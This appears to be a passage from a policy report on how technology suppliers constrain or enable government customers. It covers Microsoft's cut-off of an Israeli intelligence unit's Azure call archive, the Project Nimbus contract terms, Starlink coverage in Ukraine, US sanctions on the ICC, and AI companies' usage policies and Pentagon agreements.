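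+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sariel was an intelligence officer in 2015, when Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of stabbings. An officer who served under him said Sariel's response was to start "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit's own servers held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. To store the calls of millions of people, it turned to Microsoft, whose engineers helped it build a separate area within Azure.

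By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. That is equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, or 36 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, though some of the data may not have been phone calls, since other army units also used Azure. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* relayed a figure of about 8,000 terabytes for the intercepted calls.

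Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. The archive also served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had recently served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the archive. He was one anonymous witness, but he described the main danger of recording everyone, which is that officials can choose a person first and look for grounds afterwards.

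### Israel's position

The Israeli army told the reporters that it worked with companies under "regulated and legally supervised agreements" and followed international law in countering terrorism. Several people who knew the project said it had saved Israeli lives. One officer said it was reassuring to know that the system would pick up a caller who said he wanted to become a martyr. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that blocking the storage of calls could harm national security, because the army uses them to detect planned attacks.

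The security argument is serious, because someone who decides to attack with a kitchen knife may leave no trace except a remark on the phone. But the archive already existed when Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023, and the army still failed to foresee that attack. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, reports that critics blamed the unit in particular for relying too much on technology.

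Even a useful programme needs limits set by someone outside the army. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote for the parliament that oversees the Israeli army. Berger, a legal scholar who once clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, thinks courts there, as elsewhere, are likely to defer to the security services. He also thinks a unit disgraced by a failure has a strong incentive to collect more data. He therefore sees technology companies as an important outside check. Israel maintains that its surveillance is lawful, while rights groups regard it as a grave abuse. Microsoft did not have to settle that dispute, because its own terms banned mass surveillance of civilians.

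### The review that cleared the army

Microsoft had already examined the relationship once. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the October 2023 attack, and that the army used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid began disrupting company events, including Nadella's speech at the annual developers' conference in May.

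In a statement dated 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's Defence Ministry had broken its terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what happened in Israel's government cloud, which other companies ran.

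Neither of these blind spots explains the mistake, since the recordings were on Microsoft's own servers. The Institute for Human Rights and Business gives a better explanation in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, which says the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

Staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were in a good position to know what Unit 8200 was storing. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had informed the staff it was running out of server space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200. An employee with an Israeli security clearance may be unable to share what he learns with managers in the United States.

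It is less clear what headquarters knew. The leaked documents show that the unit planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material, but do not appear to state the project's purpose explicitly. Microsoft said that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, that the relationship concerned cybersecurity, and that the company had never known of the surveillance. Its executives knew at least that a foreign intelligence agency wanted to store a huge quantity of secrets with them. They also had a reason not to ask many questions, because the company expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

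### The decision of 25 September

On 15 August, nine days after the press reports, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Protesters occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, later that month. By late September Microsoft had fired five employees over the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. The Associated Press counted more than a dozen employees who had been fired or arrested. In July, sixty investors had also demanded better checks on customers, but they held $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company.

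On 25 September Smith told employees that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", and mentioned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI tools. Smith did not name Unit 8200, and he said Microsoft's work on Israel's cybersecurity would continue.

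In August the army had told the reporters that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the Defence Ministry had been using its storage.

### Finding a breach without reading the files

Microsoft's investigators worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. A cloud company bills customers for what they use, so its records can show how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which AI services it uses, but not whether a file is a phone call or a backup of drone footage. The journalists learned what the files contained from their sources, and Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting that drew on information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

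The rule that kept Microsoft from looking at the files also protects hospitals, newspapers and dissidents who store their data with the company. If a company regularly searched its customers' files for signs of wrongdoing, governments would soon ask for the results. Microsoft was right to keep the rule, even though here it shielded an intelligence agency.

A supplier can still ask a customer to show that it is following the terms, which puts the burden of proof on the customer without anyone reading its data. Microsoft's final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft could have asked for the same thing in 2022, when an intelligence agency began moving large quantities of audio to Microsoft's servers.

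### What the cut-off achieved

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*). The unit had anticipated the move and backed up its data, according to All Israel News (*IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*). It had plenty of warning, since the cut-off came seven weeks after the press reports. The Guardian reported that the unit had hastily moved the data out of the Netherlands after the first story appeared, and sources said it might be going to Amazon Web Services (relayed in Ynetnews, *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*). Neither Amazon nor the army commented.

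The official had a reason to play down the loss, since admitting that one company could hurt the army would encourage campaigners to press others. Some evidence suggests that the loss did matter. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost AI-powered analysis as well as storage, and that changing providers would take time. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* relayed a report that the restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. If the report is correct, the cut-off also interfered with a use of recordings that few people would call abusive.

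The unit did not depend on Microsoft for long. One source told +972 Magazine that putting the data on Azure had cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. From the start, others in the unit had disliked storing secrets abroad. Microsoft's cloud made the archive easier to build, but the army apparently could keep it without Microsoft.

Microsoft also left most of its business with the army in place. The Defence Ministry still had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the army from moving the surveillance to one of them. Hossam Nasr, a fired employee who helped organise the protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it affected only a few services to one unit. The final account confirms that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with Azure and AI services, including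 language translation.

There is no public evidence that Unit 8200 stopped recording Palestinians' calls. Microsoft ended its own part in storing them and, by making its findings public, confirmed elements of what the army had denied.

### The departures and the final account

Rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) published a letter asking the company to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that Microsoft's processing of the calls had "facilitated war crimes", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. But in December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal that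 Microsoft assess whether its human rights checks worked, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) announced in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the company's general manager in Israel, would leave at the end of the month, and praised the subsidiary's growth under him. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that a team from headquarters had come to Israel to examine sales to the Defence Ministry, amid claims that local managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. It also reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had left and that Microsoft France would run the subsidiary temporarily. In Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, company sources denied the report about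 Microsoft France.

In August 2025, Microsoft promised to publish the factual findings of the Covington review. The final account covers them in a short passage that confirms the September 2025 conclusions. It does not give the amount of data, identify the AI services or name the unit. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that it also leaves out the departures in Israel.

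According to the account, Microsoft is tightening its review of national security contracts before it signs them and will reconsider projects when circumstances change, such as when a war begins. It is also re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries, and staff can now anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used. These measures address the 2025 failure, when people close to the project knew more than headquarters did. But they all rely on Microsoft to check itself, and none would let an outsider confirm that the army's remaining subscriptions comply with the terms.

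Israel imposed no known penalty on Microsoft, but Globes reported estimates that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in the months before May 2026, leaving Microsoft mainly with desktop software. The defence ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, probably on a smaller scale. A supplier that enforces its terms this way loses some of its power to do so again, because it hosts less of the customer's work.

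### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google were ready to take that work because of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract they had signed with Israel in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI services to government bodies, including the military. Microsoft had bid for the contract and lost.

In October 2025 the three outlets that had revealed the archive reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The Wire's *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, republished from +972 Magazine, describes two unusual demands.

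The first condition bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their standard terms or the companies later change their policies. If they cut off or limited service, they would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. The officials who drafted the contract worried that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts might lead a company to cut Israel off. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted this condition.

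The second demand concerns courts outside Israel, which may order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The contract reportedly requires the company to send Israel a coded warning within 24 hours of handing over the data, by paying it a sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the country that obtained the data. An order from the United States (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from Italy (+39) would mean 3,900. If the company believed that even this would break the court's order, it would pay 100,000 shekels, which signals that some country has the data without revealing which one.

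The signals would warn Israel whenever a foreign investigator secretly obtained its records, even in an inquiry into Israel's conduct. Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that they could violate a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret, while other experts thought the method might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials wrote that their demands "might collide" with US law.

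Published Israeli documents support parts of this account. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an overview on the government's contracting website saying that "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the companies' usual terms. The adjusted terms are confidential. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer in 2021 whether the companies could ever end the service, he replied that under the tender requirements "the answer is no".

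The Nimbus contract restricts the supplier more than an ordinary "any lawful use" clause does. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as it likes, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The customer's own law therefore sets the limit, and the supplier cannot invoke American, European or international rules.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from before Google signed the contract, which warned of "very limited visibility" into Israel's use of the service and of possible links to human rights violations in the West Bank. The consultancy Google hired to assess the contract recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google later made its full range of AI tools available to the Israeli state, including the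 Defence Ministry. It expected to earn $3.3 billion from its Israeli data centre between 2023 and 2027.

The contract also formalised the kind of secrecy that had helped to mislead Microsoft. It required Google to create a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who could receive government information but not share it with the rest of the company.

### How Google and Amazon responded

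Google has repeatedly said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. It called any suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential, and that it did not have "visibility into" its customers' workloads. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent a coded payment. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless", but it would not disclose the contract's terms.

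These denials can be literally true without answering the reports. Israel agreed to Google's acceptable-use policy, but an internal Google report described that policy as a way to prevent things like sexual imagery and computer viruses. The report added that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in Israel's favour. Amazon's statement that it cannot see what customers do answers the accusation that it knowingly helped with abuse, but it also means Amazon would have to rely on journalists to discover abuse, as Microsoft did.

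If the reported terms are accurate, they also explain why Microsoft's refusal had so little effect. Three companies dominate cloud computing, and two of them had already promised Israel that they would not refuse, so there was almost no chance that all three would turn the army away.

### The case for a contract that cannot be cut off

A government has good reason to seek such a promise. Nimbus also serves civilian ministries, and a state that moves its public records to foreign companies would be reckless to let those companies cut off access because their employees protest. Some Europeans have the same worry, citing the International Criminal Court's dependence on Microsoft. Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, governments will stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones. He also asks where a company should draw the line, since if Microsoft objects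 to a surveillance programme, it might equally object to the army's use of Word or Windows.

Microsoft disabled the subscriptions it had linked to the surveillance and left the rest of the army's software running. A contract could guarantee that a government gets notice, continued access to its records and time to move them, while still letting the supplier end a specific use that its terms forbid. The reported Nimbus terms instead give an archive of intercepted calls the same protection as a tax office's files.

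EFF has asked Google and Amazon to publish an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus, disclose how they enforce their AI principles in high-risk government contracts, and commit to suspending services when there is a credible risk of serious harm. The companies could publish an assessment without interrupting the service, though confidentiality clauses might limit what they could disclose. A commitment to suspend services would contradict the contract as reported. The contract's first term runs for seven years, until about 2028, but Israel can extend it up to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away", according to Google's internal report.

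## Starlink and the International Criminal Court: foreign bodies that depend on US suppliers

Israel tried to protect itself from its cloud suppliers with a contract that barred them from suspending service. Ukraine in 2022 and the International Criminal Court in 2025 had no such protection, and they relied on American companies over which they had no authority. The owner of Ukraine's supplier decided where the service would work, while the US government used its power over American companies against the court.

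### Coverage near Crimea

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Users need only a small dish, called a terminal, so the service works where bombing has destroyed cables and masts. Ukrainian troops used it to talk to headquarters, fly drones and aim artillery. SpaceX can switch the signal on or off area by area, so it controls where an army can use it.

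In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The drones depended on Starlink and lost their connection near the coast. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn the coverage off. After Musk objected, Isaacson corrected the account to say that coverage had never extended to Crimea, though the Ukrainians thought it had, and that Musk had refused their request to enable it, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

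Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). Isaacson wrote that Musk feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor" that Russia might answer with nuclear weapons. Snopes (2023) reported that Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that civilians and children were being killed because Starlink had been unavailable.

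An owner who thinks his product might help start a nuclear war has a serious reason to refuse, and Western governments limited the weapons they gave Ukraine out of a similar fear. But Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, and ships of this fleet were firing missiles at its cities, so Musk's refusal held back a military operation rather than an abuse of state power. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked ships at Sevastopol with drones that October, or when it hit the fleet's headquarters with missiles a year later. This counts against Musk's fear, although the risk may still have been real.

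Musk gave another reason at a conference in September 2023. He said that US sanctions covering Crimea barred SpaceX from activating the service there without the government's permission, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to activate it. If so, the decision belonged to the US government, but the president gave no such order.

### The Kherson counteroffensive

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer in California to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, a region that Ukraine was trying to retake (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Particle's *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive* dates the order to September 2022 and says that staff deactivated more than 100 terminals.

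The affected area included Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to surround Russian forces, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Drones lost their connections and artillery units struggled to find targets. A Ukrainian military official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* said the encirclement "stalled entirely". Ukraine eventually retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

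SpaceX called the report inaccurate and said it remained committed to serving Ukraine. Ukrainian officials confirmed the failures at the front, but the claim that Musk ordered them rests on three unnamed people. If they are right, this was worse than the refusal over Crimea, because Musk withdrew service from soldiers who were relying on it in battle on their own country's land, whereas over Crimea he only declined to extend it. Nobody has shown that any elected official in Kyiv or Washington approved the order, so Musk's own judgement may have replaced a public decision.

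### The Pentagon takes some control

The US government later took over part of this power. In June 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the purchase of 400 to 500 terminals for Ukraine, The New York Times reported. The contract let the Pentagon decide where they worked inside the country. The purchase was equal to only about 1% of the roughly 42,000 terminals Ukraine had at the time, but the Pentagon intended the new ones for important missions.

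Unlike Musk, Pentagon officials answer to Congress and American voters, but not to Ukrainians. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. The next month the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from Maxar, which Ukraine received through a US government programme. The suspension lasted only days, but it showed that a government, as well as a company's owner, could cut Ukraine off from a service.

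Ukraine had no similarly large substitute for Starlink. Eutelsat, a French satellite operator, told Reuters in April 2025 that it had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. Germany was paying for the Eutelsat service.

### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, genocide and other grave crimes. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

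The US government argues that the court has no authority over Americans or Israelis, because neither country joined it. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. Court staff and consultants have challenged the sanctions in American courts, where one prosecutor, Eric Iverson, won temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025. It therefore remains disputed whether the sanctions are an abuse of state power.

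Citing court staff, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to a request for comment. British banks had also blocked Khan's accounts.

Two weeks later Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to reporters in June, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

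Microsoft gave British MPs a fuller version in February 2026 (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said the court had decided to cut Khan off, since every customer can switch its own users on and off. The MP Martin Wrigley was unconvinced and said Khan had no reason to stop using the account himself.

Microsoft's denial is mostly compatible with the original report. Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, while the rest of the court kept its service. The two sides disagree about who disconnected him. Even if the court did, it acted because American law had made serving him dangerous for Microsoft, and keeping his account open might have put the whole court's software at risk.

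Two weeks before the story broke, Microsoft had promised to "vigorously" contest any government order to halt its cloud operations in Europe (Chan 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). The promise did not help Khan, because nobody had ordered Microsoft to halt its operations. When Washington sanctioned four of the court's judges that June, their email accounts stayed open, according to The New York Times. Microsoft could apparently accept more legal risk than it had in Khan's case.

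### How a home state reaches abroad

When the US government puts a person or institution on its sanctions list, American companies may not provide them with services, even if the customer and the computers are in Europe. A company that knowingly breaks this rule risks a $1 million fine, and its staff risk up to 20 years in prison. Foreign companies that materially support someone on the list may be added to it themselves, as Just Security explains.

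Companies often go further than sanctions law requires because they are unsure what counts as support. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, on the news site Justice Info, describes this overcompliance as a growing risk for the court. Two US-based human rights organisations stopped working with the court in 2025. In The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026), two judges described cancelled credit cards and closed Google accounts.

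A government can also forbid companies to supply certain technology abroad without an export licence, or order a company to hand over a foreign customer's data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American warrants to reach data that American providers store in other countries. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent.

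Farrell and Newman found that the United States lacked domestic institutions for making internet companies cut other countries off. Sanctions law now partly serves that purpose. It can also make the same company a check on one government and a channel for another's power. In September 2025, after Microsoft had cut off services to Israel's Unit 8200, Smith told employees that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer". Microsoft had much less choice about Khan, whom Washington had sanctioned for pursuing Israel's leaders, than it had about Unit 8200.

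Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, wrote to American companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir about their business with Israel. At least two of them asked the White House for help, according to Reuters' *In Trump's war on global justice*. The administration then imposed sanctions on her, citing her "threatening letters" and her calls for the International Criminal Court to investigate.

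### The court changes its software

American companies supplied more than the court's email. Justice Info reports that in 2022 the court's prosecutors signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company, for software to store and analyse evidence. They also kept evidence in a system from a Boston company. A 2018 overview showed that three of the court's five main software products came from Microsoft. Herman von Hebel, the court's registrar from 2013, said the nationality of suppliers was not yet being discussed then.

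On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court had about 1,800 workstations. By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cited a Financial Times interview with the deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan. The court had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for health insurance and banking. It then decided to abandon all systems from companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026).

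Choosing a European supplier did not remove the risk of being cut off. That same month ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, dropped its contracts with the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), which links the decision to fear of American sanctions.

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court. American companies had six months to end their business with it, according to *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026). The Treasury issued a 180-day licence, valid until early April 2027, for activities needed to keep the court running, and an exemption for information technology services, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). But Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish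 report from November, says the sanctions block services from Microsoft. The exemption may be narrower than it sounds, and the court may not have left Microsoft entirely.

The European Union could respond with its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called this the "nuclear option". Using the statute would make it harder for firms like ProcoliX to leave, but would force them to choose between breaking European law and risking American sanctions.

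### What governments have replaced, and at what cost

Some European governments have also begun to replace American products. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein publishes the clearest cost figures, though it decided to switch in 2024, so the court's troubles did not cause the decision. The figures below come from government announcements, except those for the court.

| Public body | Change | Scale | Cost or saving |
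|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | Open-source software for Microsoft Office and email | Nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had new office software by December 2025 | €9 million of one-off spending in 2026, against €15 million saved on licences |
| French central government | Its own video service, Visio, for Teams and Zoom | All departments by 2027 | €1 million saved a year per 100,000 users |
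| Austrian armed forces | LibreOffice for Microsoft Office | 16,000 workstations in 2025 | Independence was the aim, not savings |
| International Criminal Court | openDesk for Microsoft Office | About 1,800 workstations | Not published |

By its own figures, Schleswig-Holstein recovers its one-off spending in about seven months. Those figures exclude the time staff lose learning new programs, and about a fifth of the workplaces still needed Microsoft's programs for specialised work. Word processors and video-calling programs are also the easiest products to replace. In late 2025 the Dutch tax authority chose to move to Microsoft 365 despite the sanctions on the court, because it found no adequate European alternative.

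Replacing cloud and AI services costs more and takes longer. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for cloud services under European control, worth up to €180 million over six years. Milward told MPs that about 1,800 of Azure's roughly 10,000 AI services were available from within the United Kingdom. A British agency that insisted on local hosting would therefore lose most of them, and Microsoft would still be subject to American law. Milward offered protections such as software that can run disconnected for a time and a promise to defend government customers in US courts. These would help most against a sudden cut-off.

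In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use AI models from Mistral, a French company, on infrastructure under French control. Washington would find it harder to cut off such a service. But the French government can pressure Mistral more easily than it could an American company, so Mistral may be less able to refuse if the ministry asks for something abusive.

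## What AI companies let government customers do

A government and its supplier, even a dependable one, still have to agree on what the government may use the product for. AI companies set these limits through a public acceptable-use policy that covers all customers and a contract, usually secret, that changes the policy for the government. At least three of the largest American suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, now let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

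### How the bans on military work fell away

Google set the best-known early limit in June 2018, when it announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees had signed a protest letter, and several had resigned. According to Fortune (2026), the revolt left the company wary of any project for the American defence industry. Google also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the refusal changed Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's.

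OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. It kept a ban on developing weapons and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon. The old ban didn't cover Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sold under its own terms. The Intercept reported that Microsoft pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon in October 2023 as a source of training images for battlefield software.

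In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, while the licence continued to forbid military use by everyone else. Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, argued in a joint post with a colleague that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should help them. Companies also had a financial incentive, and by July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

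### What the public policies forbid

The published rules differ widely in how specific they are.

| Company and document | Surveillance | Weapons | Policing | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Usage Policy (2025) | No tracking of a person's location or communications without consent | No designing or producing weapons; no battlefield management | No predictive policing; no parole or sentencing decisions | No deceptive campaigning or voter targeting |
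| OpenAI, Usage Policies (2025) | No face databases built without consent; no social scoring | No developing, buying or using weapons | No live biometric identification in public places; no crime prediction from profiling alone | No campaigning, lobbying or election interference |
| Google, Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (2024) | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | No general ban; no facilitating violence | No specific rule | No deceptive claims about democratic processes |
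| Microsoft, code of conduct for AI services (2025) | No persistent tracking without valid consent | No general ban on military use | No facial recognition for US police | General rules against deception |
| Amazon, Responsible AI Policy (2025) | No unlawful tracking or monitoring | No lethal function without human authorisation or control | Separate terms keep its face-matching tool from US police in criminal investigations | No intentional disinformation |
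| Meta, Llama acceptable-use policy (2025) | No collecting sensitive personal data without the consent that the law requires | No military use or weapons development | No specific rule | No disinformation |
| xAI, Acceptable Use Policy (2025) | No violating a person's privacy | No weapons of mass destruction | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed lists, and xAI has the shortest. Amazon and Meta tie their surveillance rules to what the law already forbids, while Google and Microsoft base theirs on whether the person consented. Intelligence agencies do not ask their targets for consent, so a consent rule applied literally would bar nearly all their surveillance work. An agency therefore needs an exception, and that exception sets the actual limit on its surveillance.

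| Company | What government customers can get | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tailored terms for selected agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence; bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship and disinformation remain | The contracts, and which agencies have exceptions |
| OpenAI | National security work with OpenAI's approval; all lawful purposes at the Pentagon, within stated limits | Everything in the Pentagon agreement except the clauses OpenAI has quoted |
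| Google | Any lawful government purpose on classified networks | The contract, known only from press reports |
| Microsoft | Approved customers can loosen content filters and turn off the storage of prompts for abuse checks | Its classified agreement of May 2026 |
| Amazon | No published exceptions to its AI policy | Its classified agreement of May 2026 |
| Meta | National security use of Llama by US agencies, their contractors and some allies | Which agencies use Llama, and for what |
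| xAI | Any lawful use on classified networks | The contract, known only from press reports |

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. OpenAI accepted such terms on 27 February, hours after Anthropic refused them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes the main clauses.

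The opening clause lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The last two conditions refer to the department's own needs and procedures, so they add little outside restraint.

The weapons clause forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The contract cites the 2023 version of the directive for testing requirements.

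A similar clause bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but only where the same authorities require a person to approve them.

Under the contract, the handling of private information for intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, FISA, the department's directives, and Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection outside FISA. The contract also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. An agency could argue that its monitoring is constrained because it follows internal rules, or that data sold openly is not private.

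The last of the original clauses forbids use of the AI for domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. The Act, passed in 1878, generally keeps the Army out of policing, but other statutes make exceptions, such as the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops against unrest.

Critics attacked the deal at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and on 2 March the company announced an amendment. The amendment forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It also states that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through commercially acquired personal data. In US surveillance law, "US persons" mainly means citizens and permanent residents,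 so foreign students, visitors and asylum seekers appear to fall outside this protection.

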